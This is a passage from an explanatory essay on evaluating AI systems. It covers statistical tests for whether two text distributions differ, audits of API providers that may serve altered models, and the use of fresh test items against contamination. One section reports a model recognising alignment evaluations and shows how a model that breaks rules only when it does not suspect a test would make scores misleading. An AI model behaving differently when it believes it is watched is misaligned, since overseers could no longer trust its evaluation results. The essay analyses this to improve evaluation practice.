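$$\max\left(\frac{n^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{n^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right)$$

(Both results measure distance by the plain sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.) Requirements are higher still for a tester who wants to accept distributions that are merely close. That is usually the practical question, because hardly anyone expects a test set to match real use exactly. Leaving out constants and the dependence on $\varepsilon$, the requirements are:

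| Question | Growth with $n$ | A million possible texts | $10^{1277}$ possible texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or far from uniform? | $n^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | about $10^{638}$ |
| Equal, or far apart? | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | about $10^{851}$ |
| Close, or far apart? | $n/\log n$ | about 72,000 | about $10^{1273}$ |

Sculley and colleagues are right if testing equality means certifying from samples alone that two arbitrary distributions over long texts are close in total variation. That would take $10^{638}$ samples, which nobody will ever collect, so "vacuous" is hardly too strong.

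These worst-case results, however, describe what a tester needs to guard against every possible pair of distributions, including pairs constructed to differ in no recognisable way, like the random half of a million texts. Real differences between bodies of text usually show up in features such as length, vocabulary or subject. Language is also far from uniform, since at most points in a sentence only a few continuations are likely.

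No test can establish that two distributions are exactly equal, whether they are distributions of text or of anything else. Tossing a coin many times can show that its chance of heads is between, say, 49% and 51%, but not that it is exactly 50%. For long texts, the worst-case results rule out showing even approximate equality of this kind, though they don't rule out finding a difference.

### Comparing features of texts

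The difference in how often a yes-or-no feature occurs in two distributions of text is a lower bound on their total variation distance. In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 49% of the messages from GPT-4o's simulated customers were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The distance between the two distributions of messages is therefore at least 0.34, subject to sampling error. The calculation uses only the two percentages, so the number of possible strings doesn't matter.

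A tester may not know in advance which feature to look at. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares many at once. It starts from a kernel $k$, which is a function that scores the similarity of two texts, and asks whether texts from the same source are more alike than texts from different sources:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z)$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent draws from $Q$. (Many texts call this quantity the squared MMD.)

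Suppose a kernel compares two-word replies by counting the positions at which they have the same word. Model $P$ outputs "blue sky" or "blue sea", and model $Q$ outputs "blue sky" or "grey sea", each with probability 1/2.

- Two replies from $P$ always agree on the first word and agree on the second half the time, so they share 1.5 words on average.
- Two replies from $Q$ agree on each word half the time, for an average of 1.
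- A reply from $P$ and a reply from $Q$ also agree on each word half the time, for an average of 1.

The MMD is $1.5+1-2\times1=0.5$. With this kernel, the MMD equals the sum, over positions and words, of the squared difference between the word's frequency at that position under $P$ and under $Q$. All of the 0.5 comes from the first position, where the word is always "blue" under $P$ but only half the time under $Q$.

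Now suppose $P$ outputs "blue sky" or "grey sea" and $Q$ outputs "blue sea" or "grey sky", again with equal probability. Each word appears equally often in each position under both models, so the MMD is 0. But the models never give the same reply, so the total variation distance is 1. More samples wouldn't reveal the difference, because the kernel doesn't account for which words occur together.

Given enough samples, some kernels would detect any difference between two distributions of text. One of them counts two texts as similar only if they are identical, and another counts every substring they share. But the exact-match kernel can only detect similarity when texts repeat in the samples, which brings back the original problem. With limited samples, a tester can become more sensitive to some differences only by becoming less sensitive to others.

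*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) compares tests built on a range of distance measures. None was best throughout, although at least one usually did well. MMD suits smooth, broad differences but can miss small, localised ones. The paper also describes a way to combine several tests into one without raising the false alarm rate, which seems sensible when the tester doesn't know what kind of difference to expect.

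### Checking which model a company is serving

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to compare two models. Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. To save money, a company may quantize the model, which means storing the weights less precisely. It may also add a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the model's text identifiable later. Customers often have no way of knowing whether a company has made such changes. The changes also affect benchmark results, because evaluators often run models through these services.

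To run the test, the auditor sends the same prompts to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies to each, and computes the MMD with a kernel that counts matching positions. Only replies to the same prompt count towards the similarity. To estimate how large an MMD could arise by chance, the auditor can pool the replies, shuffle the labels that say where each came from, recompute the MMD, and repeat this a thousand times. If the original MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

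In simulations with five models, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and replies of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real alteration about three times in four. The worst-case formula would require more than $10^{100}$ replies for a space of this size. The position-matching kernel did better than the kernels without blind spots, and it lost less power than the exact-match kernel as replies got longer.

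The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (a model as served by a particular company) from nine companies and flagged 11. Each audit cost a dollar or less. At their strict threshold, we would expect well under one false flag from 31 faithful endpoints, so chance can't explain the result. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did.

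Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

A flagged endpoint may be no worse than the one it was compared with. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs had a large MMD but nearly equal accuracy, often because both endpoints failed almost every problem in different ways.

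### What later audits found

The test misses some changes. Gao and colleagues had already found it much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it on smaller models with quantized weights and found that its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected from rejecting at random. These results are much worse than the median of 77.4% suggests, though that median also covers watermarking and larger models.

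A dishonest company can make detection harder still. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a quantized 70-billion-parameter model with genuine ones, and the test could no longer detect the substitution when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized model. A company could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues also warn of false alarms, but their evidence is weak. They write that copies of the same model can look quite different, even from a reputable provider. They give Together AI as their example and cite Gao and colleagues, but all of that company's endpoints passed Gao and colleagues' test.

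In August 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues published better evidence on false alarms in *AgentProv*. They compared each of 36 models with itself, and Gao's test wrongly rejected none of them. They then tried three system prompts, which are hidden instructions that come before the user's message, on each of five models without changing the weights. The test rejected equality in 10 of the 15 cases. For three of the five models, a system prompt of one blank space was enough for the test to reject equality.

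Wang and colleagues count these as false positives because the underlying model was the same. But the test compares output distributions, and a system prompt can change those. Whether the alarm is false therefore depends on what the user of the test wants to know. It is false for a customer who suspects fraud and wants to know whether the weights are the same. Someone who wants to know whether a published score applies to the service has reason to care about a hidden system prompt as well, though perhaps not about a blank space.

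Their own alternative offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three programs that could each schedule the same meeting, and records which one the model picks. This test told apart all 630 pairs of different models but rejected only one of the 15 cases with an added system prompt. It does better because a short instruction rarely changes which tool a model picks. For the same reason, it could easily miss a change that affects only how the model writes.

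Two services that faithfully run the same model still don't behave identically. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different outputs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can change with how busy the server is. The output distributions of two services are therefore often not strictly equal, so an auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues found that one faithful implementation of a model differed from the others about as much as a mildly quantized version did, and they leave it to the user to decide whether that difference is acceptable.

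### When the probabilities are available

The worst-case results assume that the tester has samples and nothing else. A language model can provide more than that. It writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one, so anyone who runs the model can compute the probability of a whole reply $y$ by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

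Canonne and Rubinfeld studied this kind of access, in which a tester can draw samples and also look up the probability of any outcome. Their example was Google's published table of five-word sequences. They showed that the number of samples and look-ups needed to test equality or estimate the distance depends only on $\varepsilon$, not on the number of outcomes.

It is easy to see why. The total variation distance is an average over draws from $P$:

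$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right)\right]$$

In the earlier example, "yes" has probability 0.5 under $P$ and 0.9 under $Q$. A "yes" contributes 0, because it is more likely under $Q$ than under $P$. A "no" contributes $1-0.1/0.5=0.8$ and occurs half the time under $P$, so the average is 0.4, as before. Each contribution lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 replies give the distance to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether there are two possible replies or $10^{1277}$.

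For long replies, though, total variation isn't very informative. Slight differences at each token accumulate until the distance is close to 1 for almost any two models. Researchers therefore often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\log P(y)-\log Q(y)\big]\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log P(y_i)-\log Q(y_i)\big]$$

To estimate the divergence, the tester samples $N$ replies from $P$, computes the log probability of each under both models, and averages the differences. For the yes-or-no example, the exact value with natural logarithms is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx0.51$. The divergence adds up along the text, so the tester can report it per token. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 2.5 over 250 tokens.

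This simple estimate can be noisy, and it can even be negative, although the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes a method that varies less and is still correct on average. At each point in a sampled reply, it computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, instead of using only the token that was sampled. Neither method works if $Q$ gives zero probability to text that $P$ can produce, because the divergence is then infinite. This can easily happen when a service excludes unlikely tokens from sampling.

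Karvonen and colleagues check individual tokens instead of comparing distributions. A computer draws its "random" tokens with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so an auditor who has the weights, the seed and the sampling procedure can repeat the draw and see whether the tokens match. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest copies. The test detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens but needed thousands to detect subtler changes. They also showed that a company could defeat a check on average log probability by adjusting how randomly the model picks its tokens. They treat this as a general weakness of tests on distributions, although they demonstrated it only for that statistic.

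All of these methods need access that outsiders often lack. In a March 2025 survey, Cai and colleagues found that several large providers gave no token probabilities, and others gave them only for the few most likely tokens. Models that reason privately before they answer add another difficulty, because the probability of the visible answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that sum exactly.

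Testing whether two models produce the same distribution of text can be informative when both models' weights are open. A developer can also run this test on two versions of its own model before deciding whether earlier evaluation scores still apply.

### Test sets, training data and real use

No one can look up the probability that a person will type a particular message, so when one of the two distributions consists of human writing, the tester has to compare samples using chosen features.

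Testers often also lack the samples they need to compare a test set with a model's training data, because most developers keep that data secret. A smaller space of texts wouldn't solve this problem. Where the data are public, as with Olmo 3, the comparison is usually trivial. For example, if programming exercises make up 1% of the training text, the total variation distance between that text and a benchmark of only programming exercises is at least 0.99. The benchmark score can still be an unbiased estimate, because that doesn't require the test distribution to match the training distribution.

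A comparison between a test set and real use is more valuable, and more feasible for whoever holds the records. A transit agency has logs of what riders ask its chatbot. It can compare them with a test set by length, language, topic or time of day. It can also train a classifier to tell test items from real messages and then try it on items the classifier hasn't seen. Suppose half of these come from each source, and let $S$ be the set of texts that the classifier labels "test". Writing $P$ for the test distribution and $Q$ for real use, its expected accuracy is

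$$\tfrac12P(S)+\tfrac12\big(1-Q(S)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P(S)-Q(S)\big)\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$$

An accuracy of 80% therefore means a distance of at least 0.6, but an accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distributions are the same. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals by their text, accuracy stayed around 50% even though the models were different. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98% on unrelated models. A failure to tell two sources apart can reflect the limits of the classifier or its training data, as well as similarity between the sources.

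So a rejection is stronger evidence than a pass. A rejection shows, with a known risk of error, that the sources differ, and the feature responsible may suggest a fix. If riders' messages are much shorter than the test questions, for example, the agency can write shorter questions. A pass shows only that the chosen features didn't differ by enough to detect in a sample of that size. It is more convincing if those features affect the model's mistakes and the tester has checked that the test would have detected a difference large enough to matter.

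The most relevant feature is whether the model gets an item right. But a tester who can grade a random sample of real messages can estimate the model's error in real use directly, and so hardly needs to compare distributions.

It is often better to ask which of two distributions is closer to a third than to ask whether two are the same. Ribero and colleagues make this point about machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data. The standard check compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those data. It can fail even when the forgetting worked, because the unlearning procedure leaves harmless traces of its own. They instead ask whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. An evaluator could similarly ask which of two test sets is closer to real use. The answer would still depend on the chosen features, but neither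 test set would have to match real use exactly.

A tester can also use random sampling to ensure that two sets of text come from the same distribution, instead of testing whether they do. Kaggle's public and private test items come from the same distribution because they were divided at random, so nobody has to study the items to verify it. A transit agency that draws its test questions at random from last month's logs can likewise be sure that they come from the same distribution as last month's questions, but it can't be sure that riders are asking the same things this month.

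### Models that recognise a test

Sometimes the model under test can distinguish test items from real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that can distinguish evaluations from deployment is a successful two-sample test. It only needs a cue that is more common in one setting than in the other, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or an invented company name, and does not need a list of $10^{1277}$ strings. If such testing were vacuous in general, no model could do this.

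To measure the difference, one needs both the 96% figure and the rate at which the model suspects a test in real conversations. Let $S$ be the set of conversations in which the model suspects a test. The distance is at least $P(S)-Q(S)$. This bound is 0.86 if the model suspects a test in 10% of real conversations, but falls to only 0.06 if it does so in 90%.

The same two rates determine how misleading a test score could be. Imagine a model that never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, and breaks one 20% of the time when it doesn't. With a suspicion rate of 96% in tests and 10% in real use, the rule-breaking rates would be

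$$0.04\times0.2=0.8\%\quad\text{in tests},\qquad 0.9\times0.2=18\%\quad\text{in real use}$$

If the model were suspicious 96% of the time in both settings, the rate would be 0.8% in each and the test would be accurate. The test becomes inaccurate when the model is suspicious more often in tests and its behaviour depends on that suspicion.

This is worse than an ordinary mismatch between test and use, because the feature that separates the two settings also changes the model's behaviour. When riders' messages are shorter than the test questions, the error rate may change little, since length might have little to do with mistakes. The problem here resembles the dishonest provider who sends benchmark questions to the genuine model, except that the switching happens inside the model and may not involve any intent to deceive.

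Evaluators can give the model a shuffled mixture of test transcripts and real ones, ask it which are which, and rewrite the test items that it identifies most easily. The goal would be accuracy near 50%, but reaching it wouldn't prove that the two distributions are the same, since a model may respond to a cue that it doesn't mention when asked. A later model may also notice cues that this one missed, so evaluators would have to repeat the test with each new version.

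## Testing on items that did not exist when the model was trained

A model can't be trained on a question that doesn't exist yet, so Sculley and colleagues propose replacing the conventional held-out test with fresh items, which are items that came into existence, or whose answers did, after the model's training ended. An evaluator only has to know when training stopped and when the item appeared, and doesn't need access to the training data or a measure of how similar the item is to it.

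### The leakage rule

Leakage occurs when information that a tester meant to hide from a model helps the model on the test. The best-known form is contamination, where test items are in the training data. As a strict rule of thumb, Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network.

A company that serves a model over the internet receives every question an evaluator sends. The evaluator has to trust everyone there not to store the questions and train on them later, even by accident, though many such exposures probably do no harm. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets.

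Under this rule, researchers can't use a public benchmark to test models trained after its publication. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss of reproducibility in exchange for robustness, meaning scores that leakage hasn't inflated. They would replace the fixed test with a repeatable procedure, much as an exam board sets a new paper each year under the same rules. Since each set of items can be used only once, they want hundreds or thousands of models to take it at the same time, as in a competition.

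Anyone who keeps a frozen copy of a model can rerun it on last year's items and check last year's score, although those items can't give a fair score to a model trained later. The comparison of the conflict between reproducibility and robustness to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle therefore goes too far.

Fresh items protect model independence, one of the four assumptions in the first section. They do not by themselves improve target match, another of the four, because a new item may still be unlike anything users ask.

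### Leaks in new data

Even new test items can leak their labels. In Kaggle's SETI Breakthrough Listen competition, entrants had to find simulated alien signals that the organisers had added to real radio-telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and hadn't reset the timestamps, so entrants could predict the labels from the timestamps alone.

The same competition had a subtler leak. The organisers had matched the average and spread of the added signals to those of the background, but the code that added the signals stored numbers with 16 bits, while the background used 32. The tiny difference in rounding was enough to tell the two classes apart without detecting any signal.

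Neither leak involved the models' earlier training data. Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions handle such problems well because thousands of entrants are looking for any advantage, and a leak that one team finds soon becomes known to all. That seems right, although it depends on entrants sharing what they find. Someone who builds an ordinary benchmark with the same flaw might never hear about it.

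### Answers that nobody has recorded yet

Sculley and colleagues describe three competition designs. In the first, which they call prospective ground truth, the questions exist at the deadline but the answers don't.

Their example is the fifth Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, or CAFA 5, in which 1,625 teams predicted what proteins do in the cell. Biologists know the sequences of far more proteins than they have studied in the laboratory. According to CAFA's published schedule, the organisers released the target proteins in April 2023 and closed the competition that August. They then waited several months, and the test set consisted of the proteins for which laboratory experiments confirmed new functions in that time.

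In *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy than all methods from the earlier rounds. They credit protein language models, better predictions of 3D structure and the growing number of experimental results. A sixth round followed on Kaggle, and CLIST's *Standings CAFA 6 Protein Function Prediction* gives its closing date as February 2, 2026.

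The answers to CAFA 5 were less unknown than the design suggests. A protein's function enters the database only after an expert reads the relevant papers and records it, which can take years. *GORetriever* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the key component of the winning entry, a program that searches those papers. About 92% of the roughly 140,000 target proteins already had papers linked to them. In one of the paper's own tests, the program correctly linked a plant protein to the organisation of chloroplasts after finding a sentence about its role in "chloroplast development".

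The rules allowed this, and it is useful because it could save the experts a great deal of reading. But some of the winner's success may have come from finding published results rather than predicting unpublished ones. Adding the program to an existing system raised that system's score on the CAFA 5 test set modestly, from 0.587 to 0.604 on a scale from 0 to 1. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues examined performance separately on a strict set of unpublished annotations, which is the fairer test of prediction.

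Another weakness of CAFA's scoring is that it counts a true prediction as wrong if laboratories have not confirmed it before the evaluation. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the open-world problem. Suppose a method predicts ten functions, eight of them real, but laboratories confirm only four in time. The method's measured precision is then 40%, although 80% of its predictions are true. Biologists also do not choose proteins to study at random, so good performance on recently studied proteins may not carry over to the rest.

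### Newly written problems

In the second design, people write new problems for the competition. The AI Mathematical Olympiad hired an international team of mathematicians to do this, because existing olympiad problems are widely available online.

The winner of the first round, in 2024, solved 29 of 50 problems. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the company's team won the second with 34 of 50, in a five-hour run on four graphics cards. The team's score on the public problems had stopped improving in the last days of the competition, and it reached first place only on the hidden ones. For the third round, Wizwand's *AIMO*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a winning score of 46 in 2026. That would be one short of the 47 needed for an extra prize of about \$1.6 million, according to Deleted User 968128's forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025).

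The rise from 29 to 46 almost certainly reflects better models, but it doesn't measure the improvement exactly, because each round had different problems. Original problems are also expensive, so there are few of them. With 50 problems, Hoeffding's margin is ±19 percentage points, so a lead of one or two problems is weak evidence that one entry is better than another.

### Data collected after the deadline

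In the third design, both questions and answers appear after the models are final. The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, applies this to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real issues reported on GitHub. Konwinski promised \$1 million to the first open-source system to score above 90% on a contamination-free version of the benchmark (Konwinski, 2024, *Konwinski Prize*). In the first round, 616 teams entered, and the organisers began collecting the test issues only after submissions had closed (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*).

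The best entry scored 7.5%. All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* contrasts this with a top score of 75% at the time on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of the original benchmark. Konwinski wasn't sure whether the gap came from contamination of the old benchmark or the difficulty of the new issues. The contest's restrictions on entries are at least as plausible an explanation. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* points out that entries had to run offline with limited computing power, which favoured small open models. Commercial models could compete for the top score on SWE-bench.

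Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, isolated part of the contamination effect. They disguised the code that models had to repair, but kept its behavior the same. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug. The disguise lowered the success rates of four models on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On issues created after the models' release, success rates held steady, though the models needed more steps. So the disguise doesn't seem to make a task much harder in itself, and the models probably did better on the undisguised older issues because they were familiar with the code.

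This is much less than the 67.5-point gap between the K Prize and SWE-bench Verified, but it may understate the full effect of contamination, since a model could recognise a disguised bug and recall the fix. When experts gave each model only parts of the issue descriptions, they found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of tasks. In more than 18%, the model could recall details of the actual fix or its tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives a similar reason why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Some of the benchmark's tests check details that the problem statement leaves out, so a model that has seen the problem before has information it needs to pass.

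Entrants in the WSDM Cup built systems to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and the organisers tested them on conversations that took place after submissions closed. The training and test data both came from one website, LM Arena, so the test items were new but posed the same kind of problem. Apart from changes over time, the WSDM Cup was therefore close to a conventional IID test.

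### Other sources of fresh items

Competitions aren't the only way to protect a test from leakage. The main alternatives differ in what they guarantee and what they cost:

| Approach | What it guarantees | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline contest with later data | No entry trained on the test items | Closed models can't enter |
| Private test set | The items aren't public | Outsiders must trust the owner and the model's provider |
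| Renewed benchmark | The items are recent | Constant upkeep, and difficulty may change |
| Crowd voting | New prompts keep arriving | Voters may not represent other users |
| Items generated by program | An almost unlimited supply of exact items | Developers can train on the generator |
| Forecasting questions | Nobody knows the answers yet | Slow, and chance affects the results |

Benchmarks such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam keep questions private, which prevents ordinary contamination from web text. But testing a commercial model means sending it the questions, which breaks the rule against leaking them. The FACTS Grounding benchmark publishes half of its items and keeps the other half private. If the two halves are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public half has probably benefited from exposure to it.

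The LiveBench benchmark regularly adds questions based on recent news articles and research papers. It keeps the newest questions private and can release older ones for others to inspect. Sculley and colleagues still don't consider this leak-proof, because the articles and papers are already online when the questions appear. Many subjects also lack a steady supply of new material that is easy to turn into questions with clear answers.

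LM Arena gets new prompts from its users, who compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. This costs little, but the prompts come from whoever visits the site, and few visitors can judge specialised work. Developers can also exploit the voting. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on LM Arena and published only the strongest. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. New prompts don't prevent this, because the inflation comes from choosing which result to publish.

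*Generated items.* A program can create test items on demand. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hides logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks, and proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution and that removing any clue would allow another. A good score may still not reflect the intended skill. A baseline that only copied facts stated outright scored 0.737 out of 1 for recovering facts, though copying them isn't enough to solve the puzzles. Eisner also concedes that a laboratory could train on the generator itself. Training on some of a generator's items can greatly raise scores on the rest, as happened with the murder mysteries.

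Item quality is harder to guarantee when language models write the items. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used models to insert defects, such as contradictions, into passages that had answered a question. Depending on the severity of the defect, the model under test should either answer anyway or decline. An item entered the test only if every checking model approved it. An expert then checked 180 items from each of two benchmarks built this way and approved 93.1% and 88.3% of them. A perfect model could therefore lose up to about 12 points to flawed items.

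Muhamed and colleagues also offer a mathematical case for renewing a test. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap over time between the model's expected score on the original population of items and on the current one. For a fixed test of $n$ items, the probability of an error greater than $\varepsilon$ in any round is at most

$$2e^{-2n(\varepsilon-\Delta)^2}\quad\text{if }\Delta<\varepsilon,$$

and the bound says nothing if $\Delta\ge\varepsilon$. For a test with $m$ new items in each of $k$ rounds, it is at most $2k\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$.

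With 1,000 items per round and a tolerance of 5 points, the fixed test's bound is 1.3% if there is no drift but 90% if the drift is 3 points. Over 12 rounds, the renewed test's bound is 16% regardless of drift, but it requires 12,000 items. Renewal therefore helps when the population is changing, but otherwise a fixed test needs fewer items.

Muhamed and colleagues call $\Delta$ "contamination drift", which is misleading. Memorising 1,000 test items hardly changes a model's expected score on a population of billions of items, so $\Delta$ stays near zero even though the test score is badly inflated. The calculation concerns target match, but memorisation violates model independence, an assumption of the formula for the fixed test.

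### Forecasting questions

Questions about the future protect best against contamination. If an election hasn't happened, its result can't be in any model's training data, and a tester can let the model search the web without giving the answer away. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly uses such questions to compare AI systems with professional forecasters.

Forecasting tests need many questions because good forecasters are often unlucky. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% and another says 60%. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "didn't", so lower is better. The expected scores are

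$$0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\times0.4^2+0.3\times0.6^2=0.22$$

However, the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it would take more than 300 independent questions of this kind for the expected difference of 0.01 to exceed the 95% margin of error.

Questions about the same events aren't independent. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) asked models 42 questions with checkable outcomes at 11 points early in the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the models' training had ended. This made contamination unlikely, but a single ceasefire could have changed many of the answers together. Forty-two questions about one war therefore provide much less information than 42 about unrelated subjects. Li, Li and Zhou sensibly present the work as a case study rather than a forecasting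 benchmark.

### Rerunning a result

Critics usually object that nobody can repeat a result from a test that is used only once. Sculley and colleagues reply that many teams working on the same problem at once provide a kind of "real-time reproduction". They are partly right, because if several independent teams succeed with the same method, the finding doesn't depend on one laboratory's mistake. But someone who invents a method a month after the deadline has no equally fresh test to run it on.

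LAFA, the system that Phan and colleagues built to evaluate predictions of protein function, deals with both problems. Developers submit each method in a container, a software package that holds the program and everything it needs to run. The containers can't fetch new data. Roughly every eight weeks, when the protein database adds new laboratory results, LAFA grades the stored predictions again. Developers can enter a new method at any release and submit a retrained method as a separate entry.

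LAFA started with three submitted methods and four simple baselines, and its first evaluation covered only 7,401 proteins. But it shows that evaluators can combine new answers with repeatable grading. It also eases the open-world problem, because a correct prediction that looked wrong in November can be credited in March. The same approach would work for other subjects where new answers keep appearing and developers will provide a working copy of their system.

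### Models that can't enter, and tests that outsiders can't see

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand over their flagship models, so offline contests can't test them. The contests with the best protection against leakage therefore usually exclude the models that most people want to know about. ARC Prize, for example, publishes commercial models' scores separately from its Kaggle contests. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the first milestone prize for its interactive games went to a system built on a small open-source language model.

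Evaluators can include closed models by sending every provider the same new items at nearly the same time and then retiring them. This satisfies the leakage rule if nobody relies on the items again. Evaluators can also publish difficult problems whose solutions aren't public. For the First Proof challenge, leading mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems that they had solved themselves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model on all ten and shared its attempts. No one outside the company needed access to the model, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it had run the model, and judging the proofs required experts.

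Private tests also require trust. To reduce how much is needed, Truong and colleagues suggest keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions and answer key, while the design includes the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

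Truong and colleagues acknowledge that questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI than when testing students, because students remember only a few questions while a model's provider receives an exact copy of them all. They also discuss conflicts of interest, using Scale AI as an example. Scale AI runs private tests called SEAL and supplies training data to developers, so its clients' training data could resemble its tests even if no question leaks.

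A public design would let outsiders judge whether a test measures the right thing, but not find errors in a secret answer key or questions that happen to suit one client. Publishing retired questions would help expose both problems, as would giving an independent auditor access to the current ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition systems on private data, has the further advantage of selling neither training data nor models.

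### Fresh items that aren't new problems

A question written after a model was trained has new text, but it may restate an older problem without its author knowing. The earlier discussion of semantic duplicates showed how common such equivalents can be.

Comparing older and newer items can still reveal contamination. Truong and colleagues mention a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the Codeforces website but none of ten recent ones. If the two sets had been equally difficult for it, the chance that all ten successes would fall among the older problems would be

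$$1\Big/\binom{20}{10}=\frac{1}{184{,}756}$$

Luck can't explain that result, but a difference in difficulty between the old and recent problems might. The comparison also would have missed the contamination if the recent problems had been rewordings of old ones, because GPT-4 might then have solved both.

Whether a tester should remove such rewordings depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about unfamiliar kinds of problem, recent items aren't enough, and the tester has to choose a new kind deliberately. The organisers of Kaggle's OpenVaccine competition did something like this when they tested the winning methods for predicting how fast RNA molecules break down on much longer molecules than any in the competition data. Sculley and colleagues report that the methods worked on these too.

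### Looking up the answer during the test

If a model has web access, the answer to a test item can leak even when the training data contain nothing about the item. Suppose an evaluator uses a GitHub issue opened last month, after the model's training ended. If a programmer fixed the issue last week, the model can search for the solution and copy it.

The K Prize avoids this by cutting off network access. That is reasonable for a coding contest, but it rules out testing skills such as finding documentation. Another solution is to use tasks with no public answer. AI Engineer (2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers commissioned 113 original programming tasks instead of collecting bugs that someone had already fixed. This reduces both contamination and lookup, at least until someone publishes a solution.

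Forecasting has the same problem when researchers use past events to avoid waiting for new ones. A search engine may return an article published after the event. Li, Li and Zhou also cite evidence that models told to pretend they don't know an outcome don't behave like models that really don't know it, so they gave the models only news from before each question's date. Testers who ask about future events don't need these precautions, but they have to wait for the answers.

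### Separating a harder test from a weaker model

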